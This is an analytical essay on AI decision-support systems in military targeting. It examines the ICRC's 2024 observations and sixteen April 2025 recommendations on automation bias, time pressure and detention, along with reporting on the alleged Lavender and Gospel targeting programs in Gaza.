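A machine-learning system compares what it observes with examples from its training. The ICRC pointed out that in war this training data soon becomes obsolete, because an enemy will deliberately behave in unpredictable and deceptive ways. Fighters who learn that an army tracks phones will stop carrying them. Civilians also change their habits. A family fleeing bombardment might share one phone and travel at night, and a system trained before the war might classify them as an armed cell.

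One remedy is to keep training the system during the war, and Holland Michel reported that some militaries hope to let users do this in the field. But the ICRC had warned in 2021 that a system that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to predict. Analysts would also be using a later version than the one their army had tested.

The output is also often hard to question. The ICRC gave the example of a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. The user does not learn what the 85% is based on. It might reflect little more than how closely the vehicle resembles the tanks in the training data, which would not show whether the crew is surrendering or who lives in the house behind it. A machine-learning system also forms its own assumptions about what its data mean, and these are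 harder to check or show to the user in more complex systems. The ICRC concluded that even a user who is willing to examine the output may be unable to do so meaningfully.

In 2021 the ICRC cited an experiment in which researchers tricked an image classifier into labelling a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. An analyst would catch this mistake at once by looking at the picture, but not if they received only the word "rifle". The ICRC also worried about people whom the software might misread even when nobody was trying to trick it, such as police officers, who carry weapons legitimately.

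Errors can also pass from one system into the next. Holland Michel gave the example of a mapping system that shows a civilian building in the wrong place, which distorts all later analysis and planning for that area. Suppose the building is a clinic and the map puts it 300 metres from its true location. A second program, which estimates civilian harm, draws a circle around the target, finds no clinic inside it and returns a low estimate. A planning tool then uses that estimate to recommend a large bomb. The officer sees a low estimate and a suitable weapon. Checking the second and third programs would not reveal the error, because both worked as designed and the mistake is in the map.

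The ICRC listed these "cascading errors" among the additional uncertainties unique to machine learning. "Unique" seems too strong, since an error in a map would also carry through a chain of simple formulas. Machine learning does make the first error harder to anticipate in testing. Linking the programs into one tool creates a separate problem, because it can remove the people who used to look at each step's result before passing it on.

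### The rubber stamp

In an older targeting process, one person might identify the target, another study its surroundings and a third choose the weapon. Holland Michel described how a single complex system can merge these steps into one output, so that the human's only role is "either approving or negating a proposed plan". Deciding whether to rely on the system becomes harder as it takes over more steps, because the person has to trust the identification, the harm estimate and the choice of weapon together. Automation bias makes approval more likely, particularly when the output matches what the user already expected.

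The ICRC took up this point in its observations and warned against a decision-maker who relies blindly on the output and provides a human "rubber stamp". It holds that people must make the legal determinations about an attack. The law also requires them to base their assessment on information from all available sources. One system's output is only part of that information, so an officer who bases a legal assessment solely on it is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

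The ICRC qualified its statement with "unlikely", and its reference to "any one" output leaves a gap. An officer might consult two programs that both draw on the same drone feed, then claim not to have relied on a single output. The ICRC's suggested safeguards partly close this gap because they include designing systems so that users can check an output against another source of information, and a second program using the same feed would hardly count as another source.

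Under the ICRC's legal argument, the officer is at fault because she did not properly check whether the attack was lawful. The duty to check exists mainly to protect civilians, and the argument does not rely on dignity. If the man she approved as a target turns out to be a fighter with nobody near him, her procedure is still at fault, but the argument gives no basis for concluding that she wronged him. Under Heyns's argument, she would have wronged him if nobody had considered whether killing him was necessary.

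Holland Michel had a different idea of what a decision is. He insisted that decision-support systems never make decisions, and that a person who does exactly what the system proposes has still decided. This view usefully stops an officer from blaming the software, but it also means that any click counts as a human decision, however little thought went into it. An army could therefore satisfy a demand for "human decisions" without changing anything.

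The ICRC went further, saying that users must be able to scrutinize the available information independently, including the system's assumptions and uncertainties, and must keep the "operational capacity" to disregard its output. The second condition depends partly on the user's organization, because an officer whose superiors treat every rejection as a delay may understand the system perfectly and still not be free to overrule it. The ICRC expanded these demands into more detailed recommendations in April 2025.

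### Speed

Armies want decision-support systems largely because they are fast. Holland Michel cited an experiment in which a planning tool cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. He also reported estimates that the time needed to find and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, and from minutes to seconds. He cautioned that these estimates assume people will not need longer to validate the output of a more complex system, and that the law may limit how far an army can shorten that validation.

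Faster targeting also lets an army nominate more targets. In the press report about Gospel, a former Israeli military official claimed that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. This is one official's account, but it illustrates how the workload grows. If an analyst spent an hour checking each nomination, 100 nominations a day would occupy about 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which a large army could probably provide. Rapid approval is therefore partly a staffing decision, and an army that chooses it cannot blame only the speed of the software.

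Adding reviewers is harder when the tools move down the chain of command. Complex decision-support systems were once used mainly at higher headquarters, which had large teams of analysts. Holland Michel expected them to reach soldiers through tablets, phones and weapon scopes. A soldier who gets a recommendation through a weapon scope has no such team and usually very little time.

The ICRC accepted that a faster tempo can bring a military advantage, but warned that time pressure endangers civilians if it prevents people from considering information from different sources. It recommended attention to "tactical patience", which means slowing down a targeting process to leave time for deliberation. It cited a 2016 guide from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned to show that slowing down can reduce civilian casualties. A military audience will find it harder to dismiss the idea as humanitarian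 wishful thinking when an army has taught it.

The ICRC also became firmer in asking for time. In 2021 it wrote that systems "may need to be designed" to inform decisions at "human speed". In 2024 it wrote that armed forces should take measures to preserve "sufficient time and space" for human judgment and deliberation. It did not say how much time is sufficient, and a single figure would be hard to justify for both a planned strike on a building and the defence of a ship against a missile.

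Fast software can still protect civilians. According to Holland Michel, existing programs for estimating civilian harm generally give a static result, so somebody has to rerun them when the facts change. A program that updated its estimate as soon as people walked into the blast radius could lead an officer to call off a strike she would otherwise have allowed. The ICRC's position allows for this. A machine could do the analysis in seconds, and the officer could use the hours saved to consider her decision, though armies that buy the software to strike faster will be reluctant to use the time that way.

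### Dignity as something at risk

The ICRC's 2024 observations mention dignity once, stating that humans must keep control and exercise judgment wherever a decision endangers the "life and dignity" of people caught up in a conflict. The ICRC cited its earlier paper for this position, but the corresponding sentence there refers only to risks to life. The ICRC therefore added dignity when it wrote about decision support, but it used the word differently than in 2019, when dignity was a reason why a human must be involved in the use of force. In the 2024 observations, dignity is one of two things that a bad decision might damage, and the ICRC did not explain how approving a machine's proposal would damage it.

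The same use of "dignity" appears on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which began a series on AI in military decision-making in August 2024. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl opened the series with *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024). They warned that these systems could erode human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives, "their dignity, and their communities". Dignity is again one item in a list of what is at stake. The post's argument is about the loss of judgment and would be just as strong without the word.

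The series also covered ethics and included outside experts. The ICRC's *Transcending weapon systems* (2024) deals with the ethical challenges of systems that are supposed to assist commanders without replacing them. In *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024), Erica Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy, compared human and machine decisions and set out the counter-argument that AI-enabled decisions can be as bad as human ones or worse. Evidence could in principle settle that dispute, because it is about outcomes. The dignity objection to autonomous weapons, by contrast, was supposed to hold even if machines produced better outcomes.

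In 2024 the ICRC also covered AI in military decision-making in its periodic report on the challenges facing IHL. It had already written in the 2019 edition that humans, not machines, comply with the law and answer for violations. The report carries more institutional weight than a commissioned study or a guest post because the ICRC uses it to give its own legal views. The report and the ICRC's observations are therefore the best starting points for a government that wants to know what the ICRC thinks the law requires, while Holland Michel and the blog's guests are experts whom the ICRC thought worth hearing.

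## The ICRC's sixteen recommendations of April 2025

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI. The ICRC responded on 11 April 2025 with a seven-page submission and a four-page annex. The annex turned the ICRC's 2024 warnings into sixteen recommendations to states, armed forces and developers on AI decision-support systems. The ICRC described the recommendations as "preliminary" and "non-exhaustive", and they are not binding, but they are a good starting point for officers who want to know what the ICRC expects of them.

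The table sorts the recommendations by stage and gives the verb in the main demand of each.

| Stage | No. | What the ICRC asks for | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle | 1 | Human control and judgment in decisions that put life, liberty and dignity at risk | must |
| Design | 2 | Interfaces that users can follow and challenge | should |
| Design | 3 | Reliable and representative data, including data on civilians | should |
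| Design | 4 | Measures against bias | should |
| Design | 8 | Tools built specifically to protect civilians | should consider |
| Testing | 5 | Realistic tests, including tests for automation bias | should |
| Testing | 6 | New tests after changes or disappointing results | should |
| Legal review | 7 | Review of systems that form part of a weapon or of the process for using one | must |
| Use | 9 | A prior decision on whether to use the tool at all | should ("must never" for nuclear command) |
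| Use | 10 | No feeding of weapons that attack people autonomously | must |
| Use | 11 | Doctrine and procedures that ensure lawful use | need to |
| Use | 12 | Training for every user | should |
| Use | 13 | Checks against all sources reasonably available | must |
| Use | 14 | No worsening of detainees' treatment | must |
| Use | 15 | Tactical patience | should consider |
| Review afterwards | 16 | After-action reviews, and suspension of faulty systems | should |

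### Control and judgment

Under Recommendation 1, states and all parties to armed conflicts, including armed groups, must preserve human control and judgment in decisions that pose risks to "the life, liberty, and dignity" of people affected by the conflict. An AI-DSS must help people decide and must not "impair or displace" their decision-making.

"Impair" is the stricter of the two verbs. An army that keeps an officer in the process has not displaced her, but it may still impair her judgment if its software sends her more files than she can read. Having an approver is therefore not enough to satisfy recommendation 1. The ICRC doesn't explain how much impairment is too much.

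The word "dignity" appears once in the submission and once in the annex, each time in a version of this sentence, to help define which decisions need human control. It adds little for targeting, because any decision to bomb someone already puts a life at risk. "Liberty" and "dignity" matter more for decisions that kill nobody, such as whether to detain someone and how to treat them in detention. The ICRC writes that human judgment is crucial to "addressing ethical concerns" about decision support, but it doesn't explain what these concerns are. It is much blunter about autonomous weapons that target people, which it calls ethically unacceptable in the same submission.

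### Before the system reaches an analyst

Under recommendation 2, developers should design interfaces that present information coherently, don't overwhelm users, and allow them to challenge the output. Users should be able to understand how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight the system gives each dataset, and how current the data are. For example, an analyst who receives a man's file would see which of his phone calls counted against him, how heavily, and when they took place.

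These aims compete, since every added explanation gives the analyst more to read. Some systems also cannot meet the second aim. The ICRC writes that complex machine learning can make it difficult, "or even impossible", for a user to understand why an input produced a given output. A developer could "maximize" the transparency of such a system, as the ICRC recommends, and the analyst could still be unable to understand its output. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain, but it has not proposed the same rule for software that advises.

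Recommendations 3 and 4 deal with data. The ICRC wants datasets to cover where civilians are, how they move and how they behave, which would help in cases such as a displaced family that travels at night and shares one phone. It also wants developers and users to reduce bias, for instance by using data broken down by sex, age and disability. If almost every known fighter in the training data is a young man, a system may treat being a young man as evidence of being a fighter. Under recommendation 8, states and developers should consider building tools specifically to protect civilians, and should invest in data on how civilians are likely to react to an operation.

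Developers first have to assess automation bias during testing. Recommendation 5 covers tests in simulated war conditions, with a deceptive enemy and civilians who behave realistically. The tests should also cover how users are likely to interact with the system and whether they over-rely on it.

In practice, this means testing the analyst and the software together. Suppose testers give an analyst 100 nominations at the pace she would face in war, and ten of them are civilians whom other records would have cleared. The software's 90% accuracy doesn't measure how many of those ten she would catch. Her review protects most of them if she rejects nine, but almost none if she rejects only one. In the second case, the testers can repeat the exercise with more time per file to find out whether haste was the cause. The ICRC doesn't describe such an experiment or set a pass mark, but a developer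 would probably need something similar to measure automation bias.

Recommendation 6 adds that developers should test again whenever someone changes the system or its intended use, or when the system performs worse than expected in the field. Users should also learn the limits of the tests, including whether the system has worked only in simulation.

Recommendation 7 concerns legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The ICRC reads "method" broadly enough to include software that influences how an army uses its weapons. On that reading, states must review an AI-DSS that forms part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. The review must take account of automation bias, so the lawyer has to consider how people use the software as well as the software itself. If tests showed that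 analysts working at the planned pace approved nearly everything, she could make her approval conditional on a slower pace or more staff. The ICRC does not require such conditions or ask states to publish their reviews.

Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, and Israel and the United States are not parties. In a November 2025 post on the ICRC's blog, Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, offered another basis for requiring legal reviews. Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which both countries have joined, obliges states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. They argue that a state cannot do this when using a new detention technology unless it first reviews the technology's legality. The same reasoning would seem to apply to targeting. The annex also cites Article 1, but only to support a suggestion that states "should consider" reviewing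 every AI-DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain.

### At the screen

In recommendation 9, the ICRC says armed forces should ask whether they need an AI decision support system at all before deciding how to use one. It rules these systems out for nuclear command and control. Elsewhere, it says armed forces should use them only for the tasks and settings for which they have tested them. A system tested on tanks in open country would need new tests before being used to identify people in a city.

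Under Recommendation 12, every user should learn how the system produces its outputs, where it tends to fail and how an enemy could trick it. Users should also learn to notice their own automation bias and keep practising in realistic exercises. This training helps only if they have other evidence to check the outputs against.

Recommendation 13 deals with that evidence. It is the ICRC's most direct instruction to the person who approves a target:

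- she must assess information from all sources reasonably available;
- she must not use the system's output as the only basis for a legal assessment;
- she needs to cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence.

The ICRC's reason is that other sources may show the output is wrong, incomplete or lacking context. A score based on a man's calls, for example, will not show that he is the district's only ambulance driver, but a local informant may know this.

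The phrase "reasonably available" is a problem because an army can limit what is available to its analysts. If it gives them one screen and one minute, they will have very little information, and the army could claim that they checked everything they reasonably could. That claim is weak if the army set those limits itself, since the law requires it to do everything feasible to verify a target. But the ICRC doesn't say so in the annex, and a commander in a hurry will interpret the phrase in their own favour.

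The ban on using the output as the sole basis also leaves room for an analyst to rely on it almost entirely. She could glance at a drone feed of a man entering a house, learn nothing new about who he is, and approve the strike because of his score. Campaigners at Article 36, an organization named after the treaty provision, want a stricter rule. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call for rules that would prevent AI systems from serving as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, and for states to stop using AI to recommend targets until such rules exist. "Primary" would cover this analyst, but it is harder to apply than "sole" because an investigator would have to establish how much weight she gave to each piece of evidence, rather than just whether she looked at anything else.

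Under recommendation 15, the first to address time, armed forces "should consider how to maintain" practices such as tactical patience, or deliberately slowing down. In 2024 the ICRC had written that armed forces should take measures to preserve "sufficient" time and space for human judgment. The newer text is softer, since an army could comply by considering such practices and deciding against them.

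This is odd, because the ICRC's own blog had already presented time pressure as a large part of the problem. In a 2024 post, Zhou and Greipl linked over-reliance on machine output to the limited time decision-makers have to check or challenge it. They added that the growing tempo of operations and the drive for faster decisions contribute to this.

Delay can be dangerous too, which is probably why the ICRC did not simply tell armies to slow down. The ICRC could also reply that recommendation 13 already protects time indirectly, because someone who has to compare a target nomination with all the other available intelligence needs enough time to do so. An army that allows her less prevents her from doing what the recommendation says she "must" do. This is a good reply, so the demand for time depends much more on recommendation 13 than on recommendation 15.

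### After the strike

Under recommendation 16, users should carry out timely and objective after-action reviews. The reviews should cover how reliable the outputs were in context, how people responded to them, and how the system's use affected civilians. The army should have a process for suspending the system if problems emerge, and for modifying, re-testing and re-reviewing it before using it again.

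This is the only one of the sixteen recommendations that provides for stopping a system already in service, and following it could reveal careless approval. Software can record how long each file stayed open and what the analyst clicked. An army that finds its analysts accepting 99 of every 100 nominations after a few seconds would have good reason to investigate, even if no strike had gone wrong. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove carelessness, since the nominations might be very good or other people might already have checked them.

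The weakness is that the army reviews itself. It may also struggle to establish who died under a collapsed building, and it may count a dead man as a fighter because the system had listed him as one, in which case the review would be using the system's score to confirm that score. The ICRC asks for objectivity but not for outside reviewers or publication. It names accountability among the subjects of its recommendations, but none of the sixteen is devoted to it.

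### How much the verbs matter

Six of the sixteen recommendations contain the word "must" (1, 7, 10, 13, 14 and the nuclear clause of 9). In some cases the word reflects what the ICRC thinks the law already requires. Recommendation 7 cites Article 36, for example, and recommendation 13 follows from the duty to verify targets. In recommendation 10, "must" expresses the ICRC's policy, because states have not yet agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The word alone therefore does not show that a binding rule exists.

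The ICRC is also not entirely consistent in its choice of verbs. In the body of the submission, it writes that detaining authorities "must" retain direct contact with detainees, but a nearly identical sentence in the annex uses "should". A single verb in a text like this is therefore a weak basis for a legal argument.

Most of the "should" items concern developers and training, where IHL has few specific rules and companies often do the work. The two "should consider" items concern slowing down and building tools to protect civilians. Slowing down would give up some of the speed that an army bought the software to gain, and building the tools would take money that it would rather spend on finding targets.

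### Where recommendation 10 stops

Recommendation 10 contains the annex's only outright ban on a way of targeting people. An AI-DSS must not generate target profiles or recommendations that "feed directly" into weapons that attack people autonomously. The ICRC explains "feed directly" as "without further human intervention".

Recommendation 10 forbids an army from using a system that lists 300 men and sends the list to drones that find and attack them. If an officer must instead approve each strike before a pilot carries it out, the wording no longer covers the case because a human has intervened, even if she approves all 300 without opening a file. The ICRC supports this reading on its web page of frequently asked questions, where it writes that an AI-DSS may provide input to a weapon system, but that the result is not an autonomous weapon "where there is a human decision-maker".

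The ICRC treats rubber-stamping, where an officer approves everything, as a failure to assess whether an attack is lawful. It deals with this through the general demand for human judgment and the duty to check other sources. Its image of the human rubber stamp could also be read to support the objection that such an officer decides nothing, so her presence should not change what the system is, but the ICRC has not drawn this conclusion.

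The ICRC's legal case against autonomous weapons would also be hard to apply to the officer. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) again stresses that users of these weapons do not choose the specific target, whereas the officer at least has a name and a location in front of her. The paper does not cover decision-support systems and refers readers to the April 2025 submission for them.

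Keeping the two categories apart makes the distinction easier to enforce. If careless approval turned a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, the same equipment could be legal or banned depending on how carefully an officer reviewed its output, which no inspector could police. The drawback of a clear line is that an army can move a system out of the autonomous weapon category by adding one person. What that person then has to do depends on the other recommendations.

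### Limits on strikes but not on nominations

The ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons include one on the number of engagements each weapon can undertake. The annex sets no equivalent limit for decision support, such as a ceiling on target nominations per day or per reviewer, or a minimum time for reviewing each nomination. In the submission, the ICRC does not explain this difference, but several reasons are possible.

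The best argument against applying a strike limit to AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) is that the limit makes up for the lack of human judgment on each strike by an autonomous weapon. According to the ICRC, a commander who activates such a weapon has to assess in advance every strike it might carry out, which she can do only if the number of possible outcomes is small. An officer using an AI-DSS can judge each proposed target as it arrives, so the hundredth need not be harder to judge than the first.

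This works if the army adds reviewers as the nominations increase. Otherwise the hundredth file gets less attention than the first. In September 2025, the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, warned the UN Security Council in her statement *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight* that the "speed and scale" of these systems, made worse by automation bias, might lead to rubber-stamping. None of the sixteen recommendations limits scale, which is strange if scale is part of the danger.

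A ceiling on nominations might also restrict the wrong thing. A nomination doesn't kill anyone by itself, and an army that receives 500 may discard 490. A long list could even help civilians if it lets the commander pick a target with nobody else nearby. A limit on how many targets each reviewer may approve per shift would address the problem more directly. The ICRC could have recommended that armies set such a limit without naming a figure itself, just as it names no figure for autonomous weapons. The difficulty of finding a number that suits every situation therefore doesn't explain why it left the limit out.

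The legal form probably explains more. The ICRC wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, which could create new limits. For decision support, it mainly asks states to apply existing IHL with more care, and IHL sets no quotas or review times. Droege made the same distinction at the Security Council. She asked for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for military AI more widely she asked states to adopt a human-centred approach and hold structured discussions. The ICRC has not ruled out new law on decision support, as its submission allows for further legal instruments "where necessary". Meanwhile, states need to write doctrine and operating procedures under recommendation 11, and an army could set a minimum review time there.

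Tact may be part of the reason the ICRC did not open with a speed limit, although this is a guess. Armies buy these systems for speed, and fewer of them might have been willing to talk if it had. The announcement of the launch event, the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*, describes the recommendations as a way to "start an international discussion". The panel included the lead legal counsel of Helsing, a defence company, and the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research organization.

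### Detainees and data points

The ICRC asks for further safeguards when an army uses AI to decide whom to detain. It writes in the annex that decisions on whether and for how long to detain someone "can only properly be made by human authorities", who can consider the person's age, health and other circumstances. In Recommendation 14, it asks the authorities to keep direct contact with detainees. Guards who talk to detainees build trust, notice problems early and can keep order without force.

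Hackett and Comninos went further, warning that AI could reduce detainees to "data points" and leave decisions about them to opaque software that has no feelings or doubts. They accepted that software might be more consistent than people, who are not always impartial either. But they argued that biased data can make that consistency worthless, and that no algorithm can replace human empathy, discretion or judgment.

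They also make a more precise, legal argument. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows a state to intern protected civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this absolutely necessary, and in occupied territory only for imperative reasons of security. The authorities must decide each case individually, and the internee can challenge the decision, which requires knowing the reasons for it.

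An AI-DSS can keep the reasons for internment from an internee in two ways. The official may not understand why the system recommended internment, and may withhold, for security reasons, what he does understand. Hackett and Comninos call this a "double black-box effect". They conclude that using a system that cannot give internees meaningful information about the reasons for their detention is unlikely to comply with IHL. Recommendation 2, on transparent interfaces, is worded only as a "should", and the explanation it covers goes to the system's user, not to the internee.

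A man nominated for attack gets no reasons, no hearing and no contact with the people who decide. Most of the difference between his treatment and a prisoner's has a good explanation. The law protects a prisoner because he is in his captors' power. An army usually can't interview a man before it bombs him, and if it could, it could probably have captured him. Nobody suggests that IHL gives an enemy fighter the right to contest an attack beforehand.

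The objection about data points, however, doesn't depend on captivity. If a score can reduce a detainee to a data point even though an official signs the internment order, the same should be true of a man whom a score marks for death. The ICRC also applies the phrase to killing. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it writes that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would "reduce humans to data points" and that people should never be reduced to objects. It does not repeat the point in its answers on decision support, which deal instead with errors, over-reliance and poor data.

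People at the ICRC have raised the dignity objection about detention, where a human official may still decide, and about killing where no human does, but not about killing where a person approves the target. This omission is weak evidence of the ICRC's views, since a blog post by two specialists is not its considered position on targeting. Still, the ICRC staff's writing on prisons is the most useful material for extending the dignity objection to machine-nominated targets.

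Some of Hackett and Comninos's practical advice would also suit targeting. They suggest "shadow testing", in which a system runs during real operations without influencing any decision, and experts assess its outputs afterwards. An army could compare the system's target nominations with the targets its analysts chose unaided. This would reveal errors that a simulation misses, at no risk to the people nominated. It would not measure automation bias, because the analysts never see the output, so the army would still need a test in which they see it.

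Hackett and Comninos also warn against moving a tool from one setting to another, for example from a country's criminal courts to a wartime internment camp. An algorithm that assesses threats in one population may give misleading results when an army applies it to another. States therefore have to conduct legal reviews continuously or repeat them. The annex already requires states to update a review whenever they use a system in a new way, and using it in a new war with a different population seems to count as a new use.

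### Statements since April 2025

In June 2025 Jonathan Horowitz, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told The National (2025) that the top priority was "to retain human control and judgment" within decision-support systems. By autumn the ICRC was paying more attention to the rules that armies feed into the software. In a working paper for a UN committee, *United Nations General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament and International Security* (2025), it warned that without legal and policy frameworks that respect IHL, these tools would repeat unlawful or harmful outcomes faster and on a larger scale. The ICRC goes further in its frequently asked questions, writing that AI can never improve a targeting method that does not otherwise comply with IHL.

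Careful approval of each target cannot correct an overly broad definition of a fighter. If an army's rules treat every adult man in a certain district as a fighter, an analyst could spend an hour on each file, consult every source and correctly confirm that the person is an adult man in that district. She would have avoided automation bias, but many of the people she approved for attack would still be civilians. Recommendation 11 is relevant here because in it the ICRC asks for procedures that prevent uses likely to make unlawful behaviour worse, but it is easy to overlook among the items about the software.

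In June 2026 Elyse Mosquini (2026), the ICRC's observer at the UN, said in *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* that AI accelerates decision-making and sometimes reduces the time available "to meaningfully verify targets or assess proportionality". Recommendation 15 mentions time for deliberation in general, while Mosquini names particular legal duties that require it. An army with too little time to verify a target risks breaking the law on precautions, so it can't treat a slower pace as merely good practice.

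Mosquini also said that the distance between operators and the effects of their decisions is growing "both physically and conceptually". Drones and long-range missiles are familiar examples of physical distance. She did not explain conceptual distance, but she presumably meant that operators deal with a score or a category and lose sight of the person behind it. None of the sixteen recommendations addresses this directly. A better interface might reduce the conceptual distance by showing operators more about the person's life, or increase it by summarizing the person in a neater chart.

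Mosquini asked for safeguards that preserve "human judgment, human control, and human dignity". In recommendation 1, dignity is something a decision may put at risk, but Mosquini listed it alongside judgment and control as something safeguards should protect in its own right. She gave no argument for this, and it may be only a speechwriter's phrasing, since her statement was short and covered topics from drones to cyberattacks.

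ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric spoke to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026, a few days after the review conference on conventional weapons ended without a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Javan Online's *کمیته بینالمللی صلیب* (2026), in Persian, and Sada El-Balad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يقترب من حسم قرارات الحياة والموت في الحروب*, in Arabic, both report that she said human judgment remains necessary to assess every attack, however accurate a system is and however well it complies with IHL. Both add that the ICRC is not asking for an end to all military uses of AI.

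Spoljaric's statement goes further than the annex in two ways. First, it requires a human assessment for every attack. Recommendation 1 calls for human judgment "in decisions" that endanger people, which an army might claim to satisfy by having a general approve the use of the system once. Second, her requirement applies however accurate the software is. Most of the annex's reasons concern machines that make mistakes and people who fail to notice them. Those reasons weaken as the machines improve, so her requirement needs some other support. The ICRC supports it with the view that the law obliges humans to make these assessments themselves. Heyns would have argued that the person about to die is owed a human decision, but neither report attributes that argument to Spoljaric.

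The ICRC does not appear to have revised the recommendations since April 2025. In July 2026 its FAQ still referred to "16 preliminary recommendations", with no additional item on speed, distance or the number of nominations.

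## UN experts on AI-assisted strikes in Gaza

The ICRC wrote its recommendations for armies in general, but UN human rights experts took up AI-assisted targeting because of the war in Gaza. They did so after the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham on 3 April 2024. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described how Israel's army had allegedly used three programs to help choose thousands of people to bomb in the Gaza Strip. The Gospel marks buildings that the army says militants operate from, while Lavender marks people. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people on the target lists and alerts a targeting officer when they enter their family homes.

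### What the officers alleged

Abraham's main sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. They said the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

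The often-quoted figure of 37,000 people depends on where the army set the rating cut-off. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described 37,000 as the peak. B. said that Lavender started to list police officers and civil defence workers when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative. On days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings.

The army decided whom to kill before it came to rely on the software. In earlier wars, the officers said, the only militants it bombed at home were senior commanders, and only after someone had cross-checked the evidence against the man, found his address and established that he was there. After the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240, the army decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes. It had not routinely tracked the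 junior members, and its analysts could not have done the same checks for tens of thousands of people. If the army had kept to senior commanders, it would have had much less need for rapid approval.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that the program was correct on 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

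The 90% accuracy figure is less reliable than it appears. According to Abraham, the sample check measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which ran ministries and a police force as well as an armed wing, so a checker might have counted a civil servant as a correct answer. One source said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Accuracy at one cut-off also doesn't establish accuracy at a lower one, which adds people who resemble known militants less closely.

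The officers said the only human check left for junior targets was to make sure the target was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list meant a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He also said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that he was listening to whoever had the phone. This would catch cases where a fighter had given his phone to his wife but miss those where he had given it to his son or older brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

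The 20 seconds were only part of the decision to strike, because B. said permission to bomb also depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians. But the officers said this examination used a fixed allowance, and that nobody weighed the value of killing a particular man against the lives of the people around him. They said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. B. said the allowance for junior operatives dropped to five after a week and later rose again.

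Some of Abraham's sources defended the system. One of them, B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought verifying each junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and accepted that the army would kill some people by mistake. The account is somewhat more credible than it would be if all six anonymous sources had complained about the system, because an officer who thinks a practice was sensible has little reason to invent it.

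### The army's reply and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a reply to the Guardian, which had prepared its own article. The IDF wrote that the "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one, and that information systems are merely tools for its analysts. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

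| Allegation | Who made it | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four officers | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Reviewers checked only that a junior target was male | Several sources; the 20 seconds come from B. | Analysts must examine targets independently and verify that they meet the legal definitions |
| The army fixed the number of civilians it could kill with each junior operative | Two officers gave the figure of 15 or 20 | Procedures require an individual assessment for each target |
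| The army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives | Three officers | A clear majority of munitions are precision-guided, and unguided ones are standard in developed militaries |

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent. Both involve software that combines information and a person who looks at the result. They differ on whether anyone then analysed that information before the target went to the team handling the strike.

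The IDF responded to the six officers' allegations mostly by describing its directives. It gave no figures for how long analysts spent on each target or how many targets they rejected. Analysts may have ignored the directives, or commanders may have relaxed them for junior targets, which is roughly what the officers alleged. The officers could also have mistaken their own units' habits for those of the whole army.

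An IDF spokesman also said that the database was similar to those of other militaries and was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which would make a database of purported members a list of potential targets. The word "confirmed" in the IDF's written reply may explain the distinction, since people in the database might be suspects until an analyst has examined them. But this matters little if the examination consists of listening to a voice.

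The denial about prediction is harder to defend. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The colonel described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that they had used the machine in Gaza in May 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture came before the war, so it is not evidence of how officers used such a tool after October 2023, but it shows that the army had one.

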